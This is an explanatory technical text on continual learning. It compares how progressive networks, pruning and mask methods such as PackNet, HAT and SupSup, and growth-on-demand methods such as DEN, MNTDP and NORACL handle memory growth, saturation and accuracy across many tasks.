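Many later methods grow linearly, and the growth per task can be small. If all tasks share one frozen network and each adds 1% of that network's size, a hundred tasks only double the total. Malagón and colleagues calculate that more than 10,000 of their modules would fit on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory, or at most 2.4 MB per task. A robot that learns one new task a week could run for 192 years before filling the card, but a system that met a new task every minute would fill it in about a week.

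Running time can also grow with the number of tasks. The method in *Little by Little* (2025) adds small components to CLIP, a pretrained model of images and text. Processing an image took 2.07 milliseconds after the first task, 2.27 after the fifth and 2.52 after the tenth, compared with 1.95 for CLIP alone. A rival method took a constant 3.25 milliseconds. The slowdown over ten tasks was small, but if the increase of 0.05 milliseconds per task continued, the growing method would become slower than the rival at around the 25th task and take about 52 milliseconds after 1,000 tasks.

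If every task adds a fixed amount of memory a, the available memory M is full after M/a tasks, however small a is. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 32 makes room for four times as many tasks if memory use grows linearly with the number of tasks, but only about twice as many if it grows quadratically.

Lesort (2020), in *Continual Learning*, recommends that memory and computation per learning step stay below fixed limits, however many training sets arrive. For a finite and reasonable number of tasks, Lesort accepts a weaker standard, under which a growing network can be a good choice if it performs better. Whether any method could learn an endless stream of tasks within fixed memory is a separate question that depends on the minimum memory the tasks require.

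### How much of the added capacity the network uses

For a finite sequence of tasks, a progressive network may be able to work with far fewer weights. In the appendix on compressibility, Rusu and colleagues examined Atari networks with two, three and four columns, in which the newest column's second layer received 12, 24 or 36 feature maps from the old columns. They ranked these maps by Average Fisher Sensitivity, which measures how strongly the agent's choice of action depends on a feature, and averaged the rankings over many networks. The network relied on a smaller share of the old maps as their number grew, and the other layers gave similar results. The newest column's own features also became less important as the network grew, and their importance was concentrated in fewer of them.

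Rusu and colleagues conclude that it should be possible to prune many of the lateral connections (remove them after training), and that this might contain the quadratic growth, but they did not try it. The growth becomes linear only if the number of old maps that each new column relies on levels off. That number can keep rising even as the share of old maps falls. For example, if successive columns relied on 6 of 12 old maps, 8 of 24 and 9 of 36, the share would fall from 50% to 25%. Networks of up to four columns are too small to show whether the number levels off.

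The newest column's importance also declines partly because of how it is measured. AFS scores divide a fixed total among the columns, so if all columns mattered equally, the newest one's share would fall from a half with two columns to a quarter with four. Importance is also concentrated in fewer features, which is better evidence that later columns could be smaller. The Atari scores also suggest this. The mean transfer score was 132 with two columns, 140 with three and 141 with four, whereas with direct connections the total number of weights would rise from 3P to 6P to 10P.

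A column has to be pruned before the next one is added, because later columns will depend on its features. Removing some connections saves storage, but it avoids running an old column only if the new task needs none of that column's features, directly or through other columns.

Another option is to make later columns narrow from the start, as Rusu and colleagues did for the real robot arm. If the first column has 30,000 weights and later columns have a tenth of its units per layer, each narrow column has about 300 weights of its own, 3,000 lateral weights from the first column and 300 from each narrow column before it. A hundred tasks then need 1.8 million weights, compared with 3 million for a hundred full-size separate networks. The number of lateral weights between narrow columns grows quadratically with the number of tasks, so the saving disappears at 180 tasks, where both designs need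 5.4 million weights.

Narrow columns work only if the old features supply most of what a new task needs, and the old features probably did not do so for the blue cube in the recoloured scenes.

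## Freeing capacity inside a fixed network by pruning and masks

Rusu and colleagues suggested pruning as a way to slow the growth of a progressive network. Mallya and Lazebnik's *PackNet* (2017) adds no columns and instead frees weights for later tasks by pruning. They took the idea from research on compressing networks, which had found that removing more than half of a large network's weights often reduces accuracy only slightly.

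### Train, prune, retrain, freeze

PackNet repeats four steps for every task:

1. All free weights train on the new task. The frozen weights of earlier tasks take part in the calculation but do not change.
2. In each layer, the method ranks the newly trained weights by absolute size and sets the smallest 50% or 75% of them to zero. A weight close to zero adds little to the sum that a unit computes, so removing it should do little damage.
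3. The surviving weights train on the same task again, for about half as many passes through the data. This wins back most of the accuracy lost in pruning.
4. The method freezes the survivors and stores a mask that records which weights the task uses. The zeroed weights are the free capacity for the next task.

In an example filter with 25 weights, training on task 1 updates all 25, and pruning then frees 15 and leaves 10 frozen. Training on task 2 updates the 15 free weights while using the 10 frozen ones, and pruning then frees 5. Task 2 now runs on 20 weights, 10 of its own and 10 from task 1. Training on task 3 updates the last 5, and task 3 runs on all 25. The filter can learn something new for a fourth task only if pruning frees some of those 5.

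Freezing the weights doesn't fully protect old tasks. Units also add constants called biases to their sums, and many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales features using running averages of their mean and spread. If the biases or running averages kept adjusting to new tasks, the outputs for old tasks would shift, so PackNet freezes both after the first task. Giving each task its own biases made no noticeable difference to accuracy.

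Each task also gets its own output layer, and the task label selects both that layer and the mask. Running the network takes no extra computation, because the mask only switches some weights off.

### Why the masks take only a few bits

A separate on/off mask for every task would take one bit per weight per task. PackNet needs less because its masks are nested: every task uses all the weights that earlier tasks froze, plus some of its own. A weight that first serves task 3 is off for tasks 1 and 2 and on for every later task. It is therefore enough to store the number of the first task that uses each weight:

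| First task to use the weight | Stored code | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | on | on | on | on |
| 2 | 01 | off | on | on | on |
| 3 | 10 | off | off | on | on |
| 4 | 11 | off | off | off | on |

With N tasks, the code recording which task a weight was trained for takes log2(N) bits, rounded up. Four tasks need 2 bits per weight instead of the 4 that separate masks would take, and a hundred tasks need 7 instead of 100. Weights that no task uses yet are zero, so they need no code. An ordinary weight takes 32 bits, so the masks for four tasks add a sixteenth to the size of the network.

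However, nesting prevents a later task from switching off an old weight that interferes with it, so the task's own weights must be trained to cancel the effect.

### What PackNet achieved on VGG-16

The main test in 2017 used VGG-16, an image classifier with about 140 million weights. Mallya and Lazebnik started from a copy trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They then added three smaller tasks: telling apart 200 kinds of birds, 196 kinds of cars and 102 kinds of flowers. They trained them in all six orders, with three runs per order, and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method got wrong.

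| Task | New output layer only | PackNet, 50% of ImageNet weights removed | PackNet, 75% of ImageNet weights removed | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42 | 29.33 | 30.87 | 28.42 |
| Birds | 36.76 | 25.72 | 24.95 | 22.57 |
| Cars | 56.42 | 18.08 | 15.75 | 13.97 |
| Flowers | 20.50 | 10.09 | 9.75 | 8.65 |
| Total size | 562 MB | 595 MB | 595 MB | 2,173 MB |

With 75% pruning, the errors on the three added tasks were 1.1 to 2.4 points higher than with separate networks, but the single network took up 595 MB, little more than a quarter of their combined size. That total includes about 34 MB for the masks and about 25 MB for the four output layers. Pruning to make room for the new tasks raised the ImageNet error by 2.5 points, and it did not change after that. Learning without Forgetting, which does not freeze weights, ended with an ImageNet error of 39.23%.

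VGG-16 has unusually large spare capacity, so Mallya and Lazebnik repeated the test on ResNet-50, with 27 million weights, and DenseNet-121, with 8.6 million. PackNet's errors on birds and cars were 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than those of separate networks. On flowers, PackNet did slightly better than separate networks, probably because a full network overfits such a small dataset. These are good results for compact networks, but the test added only three tasks.

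Mallya and Lazebnik also tried pruning whole filters, the groups of weights that each produce one feature map. With filter pruning, one pass through the network can handle every task, as long as old filters don't use the outputs of new ones. PackNet's weight masks change each filter's output from task to task, so every task needs its own pass.

Filter pruning freed too little capacity, and mostly in the wrong layers. It could remove only about 4,000 of the 12,416 filters in VGG-16 before accuracy on ImageNet dropped substantially, and 3,730 of those were units in the fully connected layers near the output. Other tests showed that new tasks benefited most from retraining the convolutional layers, which process the image. The filter-pruned network had room for only one added task and learned it badly, with an error on birds of 35.7%, compared with 24.2% for weight pruning and 36.8% for training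 only a new output layer.

### Later tasks get fewer weights

PackNet removes a fixed percentage of whatever a task has just trained, so each task leaves less room for the next. The VGG-16 layers that PackNet prunes hold about 134 million weights. After 50% pruning, ImageNet keeps 67 million and leaves 67 million free. If each later task then keeps a quarter of the free weights, the m-th added task keeps

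67 million × 0.25 × 0.75^(m−1)

To measure the effect of order, Mallya and Lazebnik compared the errors on a task when they added it first, second or third:

| Position after ImageNet | Free weights before training | Weights the task keeps | Error on cars in this position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 67 million | 16.75 million | 16.00% |
| 2nd | 50.25 million | 12.6 million | 18.34% |
| 3rd | 37.7 million | 9.4 million | 19.91% |
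| 10th | 5.0 million | 1.3 million | not tested |
| 20th | 0.28 million | 0.07 million | not tested |

The network never runs out of free weights, but the twentieth task would keep less than half a per cent of what the first one kept. At that point the network is saturated, meaning that too little free capacity remains to learn a new task well. Averaged over the three datasets, adding a task third instead of first raised its error by about 3 points. Mallya and Lazebnik therefore recommend adding the hardest or least related task first when the order can be chosen.

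Shrinking capacity is probably only part of the explanation. When the cars task came first and pruning removed 90% of its weights, leaving 6.7 million, its error was 17.84%, lower than the 19.91% it reached in third place with 9.4 million. A task in third place has fewer free weights to train before pruning, and its training also has to accommodate the frozen weights of two unrelated tasks. The experiments do not separate these two effects.

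Pruning each task more heavily leaves more weights for later tasks. If every added task kept only 10% of the free weights instead of 25%, the twentieth would get 0.9 million instead of 0.07 million, while the first would get 6.7 million instead of 16.75 million. An equal split would give each of 20 tasks 3.35 million, but the number of tasks is rarely known in advance. Some later methods prune and also add new weights once the network is full.

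### Learned gates on units: HAT

PackNet uses the same pruning percentage for an easy task as for a hard one. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, let training decide how much of the network each task takes. Their method, HAT, puts a gate on every unit, where a unit is either a neuron or a whole filter. For each task, the gate multiplies the unit's output by

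a = sigmoid(s · e)

where e is a number that trains along with the weights, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The scale s controls how sharp the gate is. At the start of each pass through the data, s is close to zero, so every gate is about half open and the gradient can push e up or down. By the end of the pass s is large, for example 400. A gate with e = 0.02 is then 99.97% open, and one with e = −0.02 is 99.97% closed.

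After each task, HAT records which units any task has used so far. It then multiplies the gradient of the weight from unit j to unit i by

1 − min(u_i, u_j)

where u is 1 for a unit that some earlier task uses and 0 for an unused one. A weight is therefore frozen only if earlier tasks use the units at both ends. This is enough to protect them. If the receiving unit is new, the old tasks' gates silence it, so changes to its input weights cannot reach their outputs. If the sending unit is new, the old tasks receive nothing through that weight.

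To save room for later tasks, HAT adds a penalty to the loss for each unit a task uses, unless an earlier task already uses it. Serrà and colleagues report that HAT forgot 45% to 80% less than the methods they compared it with on random sequences of eight image datasets.

HAT's masks are much smaller than PackNet's because they cover units rather than individual weights. A small network for 784-pixel digit images, with hidden layers of 256, 100 and 64 units, has about 233,000 weights below its output layer but only 420 hidden units. A weight mask for one task takes 29 kilobytes, while a unit mask takes 53 bytes. HAT can also switch off old units that do not help a new task, which PackNet's nested masks rule out. However, HAT still relies on freezing weights, so it can run out of free ones.

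### Masks over a network that never trains: SupSup

Saturation comes from freezing trained weights. Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) avoided it in *Supermasks in Superposition* by training no weights at all. Their method, SupSup, keeps a network's random initial weights fixed and learns only a mask for each task, which switches some of the weights on and the rest off. A large random network contains so many possible sub-networks that some of them perform well on a given task.

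One way to find a good mask is to give every weight a score and use only the weights with the highest scores in each layer. Gradient descent adjusts the scores instead of the weights. This takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

All the masks select from the same fixed random weights, so learning one task cannot damage another. Tasks don't use up capacity either, because the hundredth mask can choose from the same weights as the first. The weights don't need to be stored, since a computer can recreate them from the random seed.

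In the largest image test, Wortsman and colleagues split ImageNet into 100 tasks of ten classes each, gave the method task labels, and used the ResNet-50 architecture:

| Method | Average accuracy | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| SupSup, largest masks | 89.58% | 195 MB |
| SupSup, medium masks | 88.68% | 101 MB |
| SupSup, smallest masks | 86.37% | 66 MB |
| BatchE, which rescales one shared network for each task | 81.50% | 125 MB |
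| A separate network per task | 92.55% | 10,223 MB |

Together, the smallest masks for all 100 tasks take less space than one ResNet-50 (102 MB). They are about 6 points less accurate than separate networks, and the largest masks are 3 points less accurate.

Random weights may lose more accuracy on other benchmarks. *SPARS* (Aldaajani, Hakami and Thafar, 2026) lists results for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, split into ten tasks. SupSup reached 40.27% accuracy, and winning subnetworks (Kang and colleagues, 2022) reached 49.36%. The second method also learns a score for every weight and gives each task the highest-scoring share, but it trains the chosen weights that earlier tasks have not frozen. Training the weights is therefore worthwhile, but it brings back saturation as tasks freeze more of the network.

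### How SupSup guesses the task

PackNet and HAT need a task label to choose the mask. SupSup can guess the task from the entropy of the network's output, which is low when the network puts nearly all its probability on one class and high when it spreads the probability evenly. The right mask should give lower entropy than the wrong ones.

To guess which mask an input needs, SupSup combines all k masks into one, giving each an equal weight α_i = 1/k. It runs the input through the network once with this combined mask and calculates how the output's entropy would change if each α_i increased slightly. It picks the mask whose weight increase would lower the entropy most. This takes one forward and one backward pass regardless of the number of tasks, whereas trying each mask separately and picking the one with the lowest entropy would take 2,500 runs for 2,500 tasks.

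When tasks are similar, a slower variant discards the worse half of the masks at each step and takes about 12 steps to choose among 2,500 masks.

Wortsman and colleagues tested the fast version on 2,500 tasks of Permuted MNIST, the benchmark of scrambled digit images. The method had to infer the task from a single image. Its accuracy was 93.45%, only 0.04 points lower than after 500 tasks, compared with 94.71% for separate networks. In another run, they also withheld task labels during training. The method added a mask whenever all existing masks seemed about equally likely, and it reached 92.54% after 2,500 tasks.

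The guess about which mask to use depends on details that have little to do with the tasks, such as the number of outputs. MNIST has ten classes, but Wortsman and colleagues gave the network many more outputs. Training pushes the extra outputs towards zero, and they stay there only under the right mask. In a larger network that had learned 250 scrambled versions of MNIST, accuracy was 57.0% with 15 extra outputs and 95.7% with 190.

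Scrambled digits are also a favourable case for guessing the task, since an image resembles noise under every mask but its own. Wortsman and colleagues tested the slower variant on 36 versions of MNIST that differed by rotations of 10 degrees. Using 128 images per guess, it reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for separate networks. They ran the guessing tests on variants of MNIST and report that guessing fails when a network is overconfident on the wrong task, which is common in ordinary networks.

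### A fixed network with a mask per task still grows

Each mask is small, but the total storage grows with the number of tasks. The network in the 2,500-task test has about 315,000 weights, which would take 1.3 MB at 32 bits each. One mask takes 39 KB, so 2,500 masks take about 99 MB, or 78 times as much as the network. A plain mask takes 1/32 of the network's size, so after 32 tasks the masks take more space than the network. SupSup's masks take relatively less space on ImageNet because they keep few weights there, and it stores only the positions of those.

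For the 134 million weights and 12,416 units of VGG-16, which take 536 MB without their masks, the storage for masks alone would be:

| Tasks | Nested weight masks (PackNet) | An independent weight mask per task | Unit masks (HAT) | Separate networks, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34 MB | 67 MB | 0.006 MB | 2,144 MB |
| 100 | 117 MB | 1,675 MB | 0.16 MB | 53,600 MB |
| 1,000 | 168 MB | 16,750 MB | 1.6 MB | 536,000 MB |

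PackNet's nested masks grow only with the logarithm of the number of tasks, but its network would fill up long before the thousandth task. SupSup's network never fills up, but its masks grow linearly with the number of tasks. HAT's masks also grow linearly, but they are so small that they hardly matter. In both PackNet and HAT, the network fills up well before the masks become a problem. The output layers also grow linearly, and on VGG-16 each takes about 1.6 MB per 100 classes.

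Wortsman and colleagues also tried storing the masks in a Hopfield network, a fixed-size memory that can recall stored patterns from a rough starting point. It worked on five small MNIST tasks, with an average accuracy of 97.4%. But for masks with d entries, the Hopfield network holds d² numbers, which at 32 bits each take as much space as a plain list of 32 × d masks. Since the network can reliably recall fewer than d patterns, a plain list of those masks would always take less space.

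### How soon networks fill up

In *AdaHAT*, Wang, Bo and colleagues (2026) measured saturation by training HAT on 50 scrambled versions of MNIST in a row. Their measure of remaining capacity is the average factor by which HAT multiplies weight updates, so 1 means all weights can train freely and 0 means all are frozen. HAT had used nearly all its capacity by about the eighth task, after which its average accuracy fell sharply.

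On 20 such tasks, HAT's final average accuracy was 67.6%. It lost only 0.1 points on earlier tasks to forgetting, but its accuracy on new tasks averaged 30.5 points lower than that of a network trained on each task alone.

AdaHAT accepts some forgetting to make room. Instead of freezing a used weight completely, it multiplies the weight's gradient by

r / (n + r)

where n is the number of earlier tasks that use the weight. The value r is very small and grows as the network fills up, to at most about 0.00001 in these experiments. A weight that serves one earlier task then gets a hundred-thousandth of its normal gradient, and a weight that serves ten gets a millionth. The optimiser, Adam, rescales each weight's updates by the typical size of its gradients, which is probably why such tiny factors still have an effect.

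Average accuracy on the 20 tasks rose to 79.9%. Accuracy on new tasks came within 2.5 points of that of separate networks, but this came with 14.7 points of forgetting. Plain HAT was slightly better before the eighth task.

Wang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 photographs are harder to interpret. HAT lost 45.6 points on earlier tasks, which could not happen if all the used weights were frozen. Some part of the network was probably unprotected, so we can learn little about saturation from this experiment.

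Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, looked for a better way to choose which weights to freeze. They score each filter by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players. Suppose a network is 10% accurate without filters A and B, 50% with A alone, 30% with B alone and 90% with both. A adds 40 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 50. B adds 20 or 40, so its value is 30. The two values sum to the full gain of 80 points.

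An exact calculation would have to try every combination of filters, so Vahedifar and colleagues estimate the values from random orders. For each task they freeze the highest-scoring filters, up to a fixed share of the network.

Used capacity, measured as the share of all weights that at least one task uses, came to between 18% and 80%. New tasks may select filters that are already frozen, and they evidently do so often, because if each of ten tasks took half of the filters without overlap, the network would be full after two. When Vahedifar and colleagues barred new tasks from using frozen weights, accuracy dropped substantially.

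How a method chooses filters seems to matter more than how many it can use. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks with task labels, the Shapley method reached 71.7% accuracy when each task could use 3% of the network and 79.8% when each could use half. Winning subnetworks reached 59.7% and 64.0% under the same limits.

The longest sequence in the study divides ImageNet into 50 tasks. With task labels, neither method forgot anything, and average accuracy in per cent was:

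| Number of tasks | Classes per task | Shapley method | Winning subnetworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 57.82 | 48.73 |
| 20 | 50 | 50.45 | 43.20 |
| 50 | 20 | 40.18 | 35.40 |

In the table, the Shapley method's accuracy is about 18 points lower on 50 tasks of 20 classes than on ten tasks of 100, even though choosing among fewer classes is easier. Nothing was forgotten, so the networks must have learned the tasks less well in the first place. Two likely causes are saturation and smaller training sets, since each of the 50 tasks has only a fifth as many images as each of the ten. The experiments do not separate these causes. Without task labels, accuracy on the 50 tasks was 25.6%.

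Vahedifar and colleagues also tried letting 1% to 5% of the frozen weights change, and accuracy dropped sharply. AdaHAT loosens the freezing rule in a different way, so the two results only seem to conflict. It makes tiny, graded changes to all used weights, with the smallest changes to those that serve the most tasks.

SPARS also loosens the rule by freezing only the weights with the highest importance scores after each task and penalising changes to the weights next to them in the same filter. The rest train freely. After ten TinyImageNet tasks, the frozen and penalised weights made up at most 27% of the network. Aldaajani and colleagues conclude that the network can keep learning without saturating.

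But the other 73% is not free capacity in PackNet's sense, because SPARS stores no masks and old tasks still run on the whole network, including weights that later tasks changed. Without task labels, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by around 15 points on average. Ten tasks are also too few to show what happens in a long sequence.

The accuracies in these papers are hard to compare. Aldaajani and colleagues list 49.36% for winning subnetworks on ten TinyImageNet tasks, a figure from an earlier publication, while Vahedifar and colleagues measured between 60.7% and 63.2%.

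Bhat, Niesten and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning Beyond Experience Rehearsal and Full Model Surrogates*, consider saturation a basic weakness of fixed networks such as PackNet and let the network grow slowly instead. Their method, SPARC, gives each task its own small filters and shares others among all tasks. With task labels, PackNet was 1.6 points behind progressive networks on five CIFAR-100 tasks and 7.4 points behind on ten TinyImageNet tasks. Saturation would widen the gap as tasks are added, but the datasets also differ. SPARC reached 75.5% on the CIFAR-100 tasks and 65.7% on the TinyImageNet tasks, against 72.4% and 60.5% for PackNet.

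Bhat and colleagues put PackNet's size at 33.6 million parameters for five tasks, three times the size of the underlying ResNet-18. This estimate looks too high, because 3 bits per weight are enough to record which of the five tasks each weight belongs to, and they would add only about 9% to the network's size.

SPARC has 1.04 million parameters after five tasks, 1.90 million after ten and 3.62 million after 20, or about 0.17 million more per task. At that rate it would outgrow a standard ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million, after about 64 tasks. Bhat and colleagues list among the method's shortcomings that it adds the same number of parameters for every task, however easy the task is and however much of it the network could already do.

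## Adding capacity only when a task needs it

SPARC adds the same number of weights for every task, and a progressive network adds a whole column even when the new task is almost the same as an old one. Growth on demand is meant to avoid this waste by reusing what it can of the existing network for each new task and adding new parts only for what the old ones cannot do.

Adding capacity only when a task needs it saves more when the tasks have more in common. If every task needs about the same amount of new capacity, the network still grows linearly with the number of tasks, but with a smaller slope. Growth becomes sublinear when later tasks can reuse more and more of the existing network and so need less new capacity.

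The methods differ mainly in their trigger, the rule that decides when the old parts are not enough.

### Growing when the loss stays too high

Dynamically Expandable Networks (DEN), which Jaehong Yoon and colleagues published in 2018, use the loss as the trigger. A new task goes through four steps:

1. The method connects a new output to the last hidden layer, with a penalty that pushes most of these connections to zero. It follows the remaining connections back towards the input to find the old units that matter for the task, and retrains only those.
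2. If the loss is still above a preset threshold, the method adds a fixed number of units to each layer. A second penalty drives all the weights of an unneeded unit to zero together, so that the method can remove the whole unit.
3. Retraining may have changed an old unit so much that it no longer serves earlier tasks. If a unit's incoming weights have moved further than another threshold, the method splits the unit in two. One copy goes back towards the old weights and the other serves the new task.
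4. Every unit carries the number of the task that added it. Running task 3 uses only the units that existed after task 3, which requires a task label.

DEN does not fully isolate tasks, because old units may drift as long as the drift stays below the threshold for splitting. In return, it grows very little. On ten tasks of Permuted MNIST, Veniat and colleagues measured 95% accuracy for DEN with 8.1 MB of memory, compared with 98% and 71.8 MB for separate networks. A single ordinary network took 7.2 MB. The comparison slightly favored DEN, because its settings were tuned on the whole sequence, while those of the separate networks were tuned on one task at a time.

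The loss can exceed a threshold because the network has too few units, the task is hard or training has stalled, and the threshold does not distinguish between these causes. *NORACL* (Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to growth rules based on the loss.

*Compacting, Picking and Growing* (Hung and colleagues, 2019) tries to fit each new task into the existing network before adding capacity. Like PackNet, it prunes the network after training each task and freezes the surviving weights. For a new task, it learns a mask that selects useful frozen weights, and it trains the freed weights alongside them. Unlike PackNet's nested masks, this mask can leave out old weights that interfere with the new task. If the task misses an accuracy target, the method adds filters to the layers and continues training. It then prunes again to free some of the added capacity for the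 next task. Old tasks keep their exact performance as long as a task label selects the right mask. Setting the accuracy target takes extra computation, for instance to train a separate network on the same task.

Progress and Compress (Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) frees its added capacity after each task so that the next task can use it. It has two columns, a knowledge base for all the old tasks and an active column for the new one. While the active column learns, the knowledge base stays frozen and supplies features through lateral connections, as in a progressive network. The knowledge base then learns to reproduce the active column's outputs through distillation, while an EWC penalty limits forgetting of the older tasks.

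With P weights per column and direct lateral connections, the active column stores 2P numbers. The knowledge base stores 3P, because the penalty needs two extra numbers per weight. The total stays at about 5P for any number of tasks, while a progressive network needs 55P after ten. But the knowledge base changes with every task, so it can forget earlier ones.

Veniat and colleagues expect a fixed network like this to do badly on long sequences. They did not test Progress and Compress, but they trained an ordinary network with the same type of penalty on 100 tasks. Its average accuracy was 27%, against 57% for separate networks.

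### Reusing modules from the most similar task

Veniat and colleagues' own method, MNTDP (modular networks with task-driven prior), adds capacity in larger pieces. A network is a sequence of modules, each made of one or more layers. The modules of all tasks form a library, and each task has a path through it, with one module for each position. In their main experiments, a path has seven modules with 607,050 weights in total.

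MNTDP handles a new task as follows:

1. It runs the new task's images through every stored path and records the features just before the output layer. It then checks how well a nearest-neighbour classifier works on each set of features. This classifier gives an image the most common label among the five images whose features are most similar. The path with the highest accuracy belongs to the most similar old task. The comparison needs no data from old tasks.
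2. It creates a new module with random weights for every position.
3. It forms a small set of candidate paths. Each takes its modules from the similar task up to some position and uses new modules from there to the output.
4. It trains the new modules of each candidate while the old ones stay frozen, and compares the candidates on held-out images.
5. It stores the new modules of the best candidate and discards the rest.

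With three modules there are four candidates: all old, a new last module, new modules in the last two positions, and all new. The experiments with seven modules used seven candidates. Without this restriction, if 100 tasks had each added a module at all seven positions, there would be 100⁷ possible paths, or a hundred trillion.

How much the network grows depends on where the new part of the path starts. A new output module adds 650 weights, about 0.1% of a full network. New modules in the last three positions add 152,842 weights, or 25%, and an entirely new path adds 607,050.

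Freezing the modules prevents forgetting, but it also prevents any improvement on old tasks. Each task uses a single path, so the computation needed to run it does not increase with the number of tasks, as it does in a progressive network. However, finding the most similar earlier task requires running the new images through every stored path, so the search takes longer with each task.

The method has two versions. MNTDP-D trains a separate copy of the new modules for each candidate. MNTDP-S shares the new modules among the candidates and gradually learns which path to prefer. MNTDP-S needs much less computation but is usually less accurate, probably because modules that serve several paths at once train less well.

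### How well reuse works on related and unrelated tasks

The usual benchmarks are poor tests of reuse. On the ten tasks of Split CIFAR-100, MNTDP-D shared almost no modules. It used 24.3 MB and reached 83% accuracy, compared with 24.4 MB and 82% for separate networks. Each task had enough images to train its own network, and the tasks were fairly distinct.

Veniat and colleagues therefore built CTrL (Continual Transfer Learning), a set of task streams drawn from seven image datasets. Five short streams each test one ability. They measure forward transfer as

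T = accuracy on the last task after the whole stream − accuracy on the last task when trained on it alone

A negative value can come from interference or from too little room to learn.

In four of the short streams, the last task is related to the first, with four unrelated tasks between them. In the fifth, no task is related to any other. Each task has ten classes. The table gives the accuracy on the last task, so subtracting the separate network's accuracy gives T.

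| Stream | The last task | Separate network | Progressive network | MNTDP-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | The first task again, with 400 images instead of 4,000 | 36% | 65% | 72% |
| Knowledge update | The first task again, with 4,000 images instead of 400 | 71% | 54% | 72% |
| Changed inputs | The same digits on a different background colour, with 50 images instead of 4,000 | 60% | 70% | 62% |
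| Changed outputs | The first task with its labels shuffled, and 400 images instead of 4,000 | 37% | 62% | 70% |
| Unrelated tasks | A dataset unlike the four before it, with 4,000 images | 71% | 56% | 70% |

MNTDP-D gained 36 points from direct transfer and 33 when only the labels changed, and it lost almost nothing when it had nothing useful to reuse. The progressive network also gained when the last task had few images, but it lost 17 points on knowledge update and 15 on unrelated tasks. Veniat and colleagues attribute the loss on unrelated tasks to interference, since each new module connects to all the old ones, relevant or not. This test can't rule out that the extra lateral weights also overfitted the 4,000 images.

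MNTDP's search rule works poorly on the stream with changed inputs. It always keeps the early modules and replaces the later ones, on the assumption that related tasks differ mainly in their outputs. When the background colour changes, the network needs a new first module and can keep the later ones, but the search includes no such candidate. A baseline that retrained only the first layer reached 95% accuracy, compared with 62% for MNTDP-D. MNTDP also depends on choosing a similar old task. When Veniat and colleagues picked one at random, MNTDP shared no modules, and its accuracy fell by about 20 points on direct transfer and 30 on changed outputs.

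Averaged over all tasks in the five streams, MNTDP-D reached 64% accuracy with 11.6 MB, compared with 58% and 14.1 MB for separate networks and 57% and 48.2 MB for progressive networks. On the direct-transfer stream, which includes five different datasets, MNTDP-D used 9.2 MB, less than four full networks would need, so even tasks meant to be unrelated shared some modules.

The long stream has 100 tasks of five classes each. A task has either 25 training images or about 5,000. The share of small tasks is half in the first third of the stream and three quarters in the second, and all the tasks in the last third are small. Average results over three versions of the stream were:

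| Method | Accuracy | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One network with a penalty on important weights | 27% | 7.4 MB |
| One frozen network with a new output layer per task | 43% | 2.6 MB |
| Separate networks | 57% | 243.7 MB |
| MNTDP-S | 68% | 158.6 MB |
| MNTDP-D | 75% | 102.0 MB |

MNTDP-D was 18 points more accurate than separate networks and used 42% of their memory. Training it took 7.4 times as much computation, though the candidates can be trained in parallel on a GPU.

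Veniat and colleagues also compared MNTDP-D with HAT, using a larger network design for both. MNTDP-D reached 75%, while HAT reached 32% after they widened its network as far as their graphics card allowed. MNTDP-D used 1,803 MB and HAT used 285 MB, so the comparison does not hold memory constant.

Memory grew more slowly than the number of tasks, but the task stream favoured this result. About 75 of the 100 tasks, including all of the last third, had only 25 images. That is hardly enough to train a network from scratch, so these tasks gain most from reusing old modules. The tasks also came from only five datasets, so later ones usually contained a familiar kind of image. A stream that kept introducing new kinds of data would probably need new modules at a steadier rate.

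### Growth signals inside the network

NORACL uses the state of each layer, rather than the loss or accuracy, to trigger growth. Raghunathan and colleagues start with a small, fully connected network for tasks that share the same possible answers, and the network gets no task label at test time. During training, a layer grows when two conditions hold at once.

One condition is that the layer's neurons already produce varied outputs. The effective dimension φ measures this as the share of neurons whose activity on a batch of inputs is linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. If the activity of 40 neurons consists of combinations of 30 independent patterns, φ is 0.75. The condition holds when φ exceeds γ × φ₀, where φ₀ is the value at the end of the previous task and γ is a number below 1.

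The other condition is that the layer's weights are in heavy use. At a chosen percentile, the weights' importance for the current task must exceed a running average from earlier tasks. If both conditions hold, a layer with M neurons gains

M × (φ − γ φ₀)

new ones, rounded down but at least one. With M = 40, φ = 0.9, φ₀ = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, this gives 7.2, so the layer gains seven neurons.

A new neuron starts with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so adding it does not change the network's output. The neuron can still learn, because the gradient of an outgoing weight depends on the neuron's output, which is not zero. If the incoming weights were also zero, neither set of weights would receive a gradient. NORACL puts an EWC penalty on the old weights instead of freezing them, and the new weights start without a penalty.

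Raghunathan and colleagues compared this trigger with simpler ones on networks with two hidden layers. Permuted MNIST had ten tasks and Rotated MNIST, which turns the digits by a further 20 degrees for each task, had five:

| Trigger | Permuted MNIST | Weights | Rotated MNIST | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 79.4% | 49,200 | 74.9% | 42,900 |
| Effective dimension only | 81.2% | 356,800 | 72.8% | 114,000 |
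| Importance of the weights only | 74.2% | 46,300 | 71.5% | 37,200 |
| Stalled accuracy on held-out data, similar to DEN's trigger | 74.4% | 42,200 | 70.6% | 35,500 |
| Growth at preset points in the sequence | 77.5% | 93,300 | 71.4% | 54,900 |
| The same number of neurons for every task | 53.8% | 75,600 | 62.3% | 47,600 |

Using effective dimension alone as the trigger adds capacity far too often. The trigger similar to DEN's added fewer weights than NORACL, so its lower accuracy may be partly due to the smaller network. This variant also lacked DEN's selective retraining and unit splitting, so the comparison is weak evidence about DEN as a whole.

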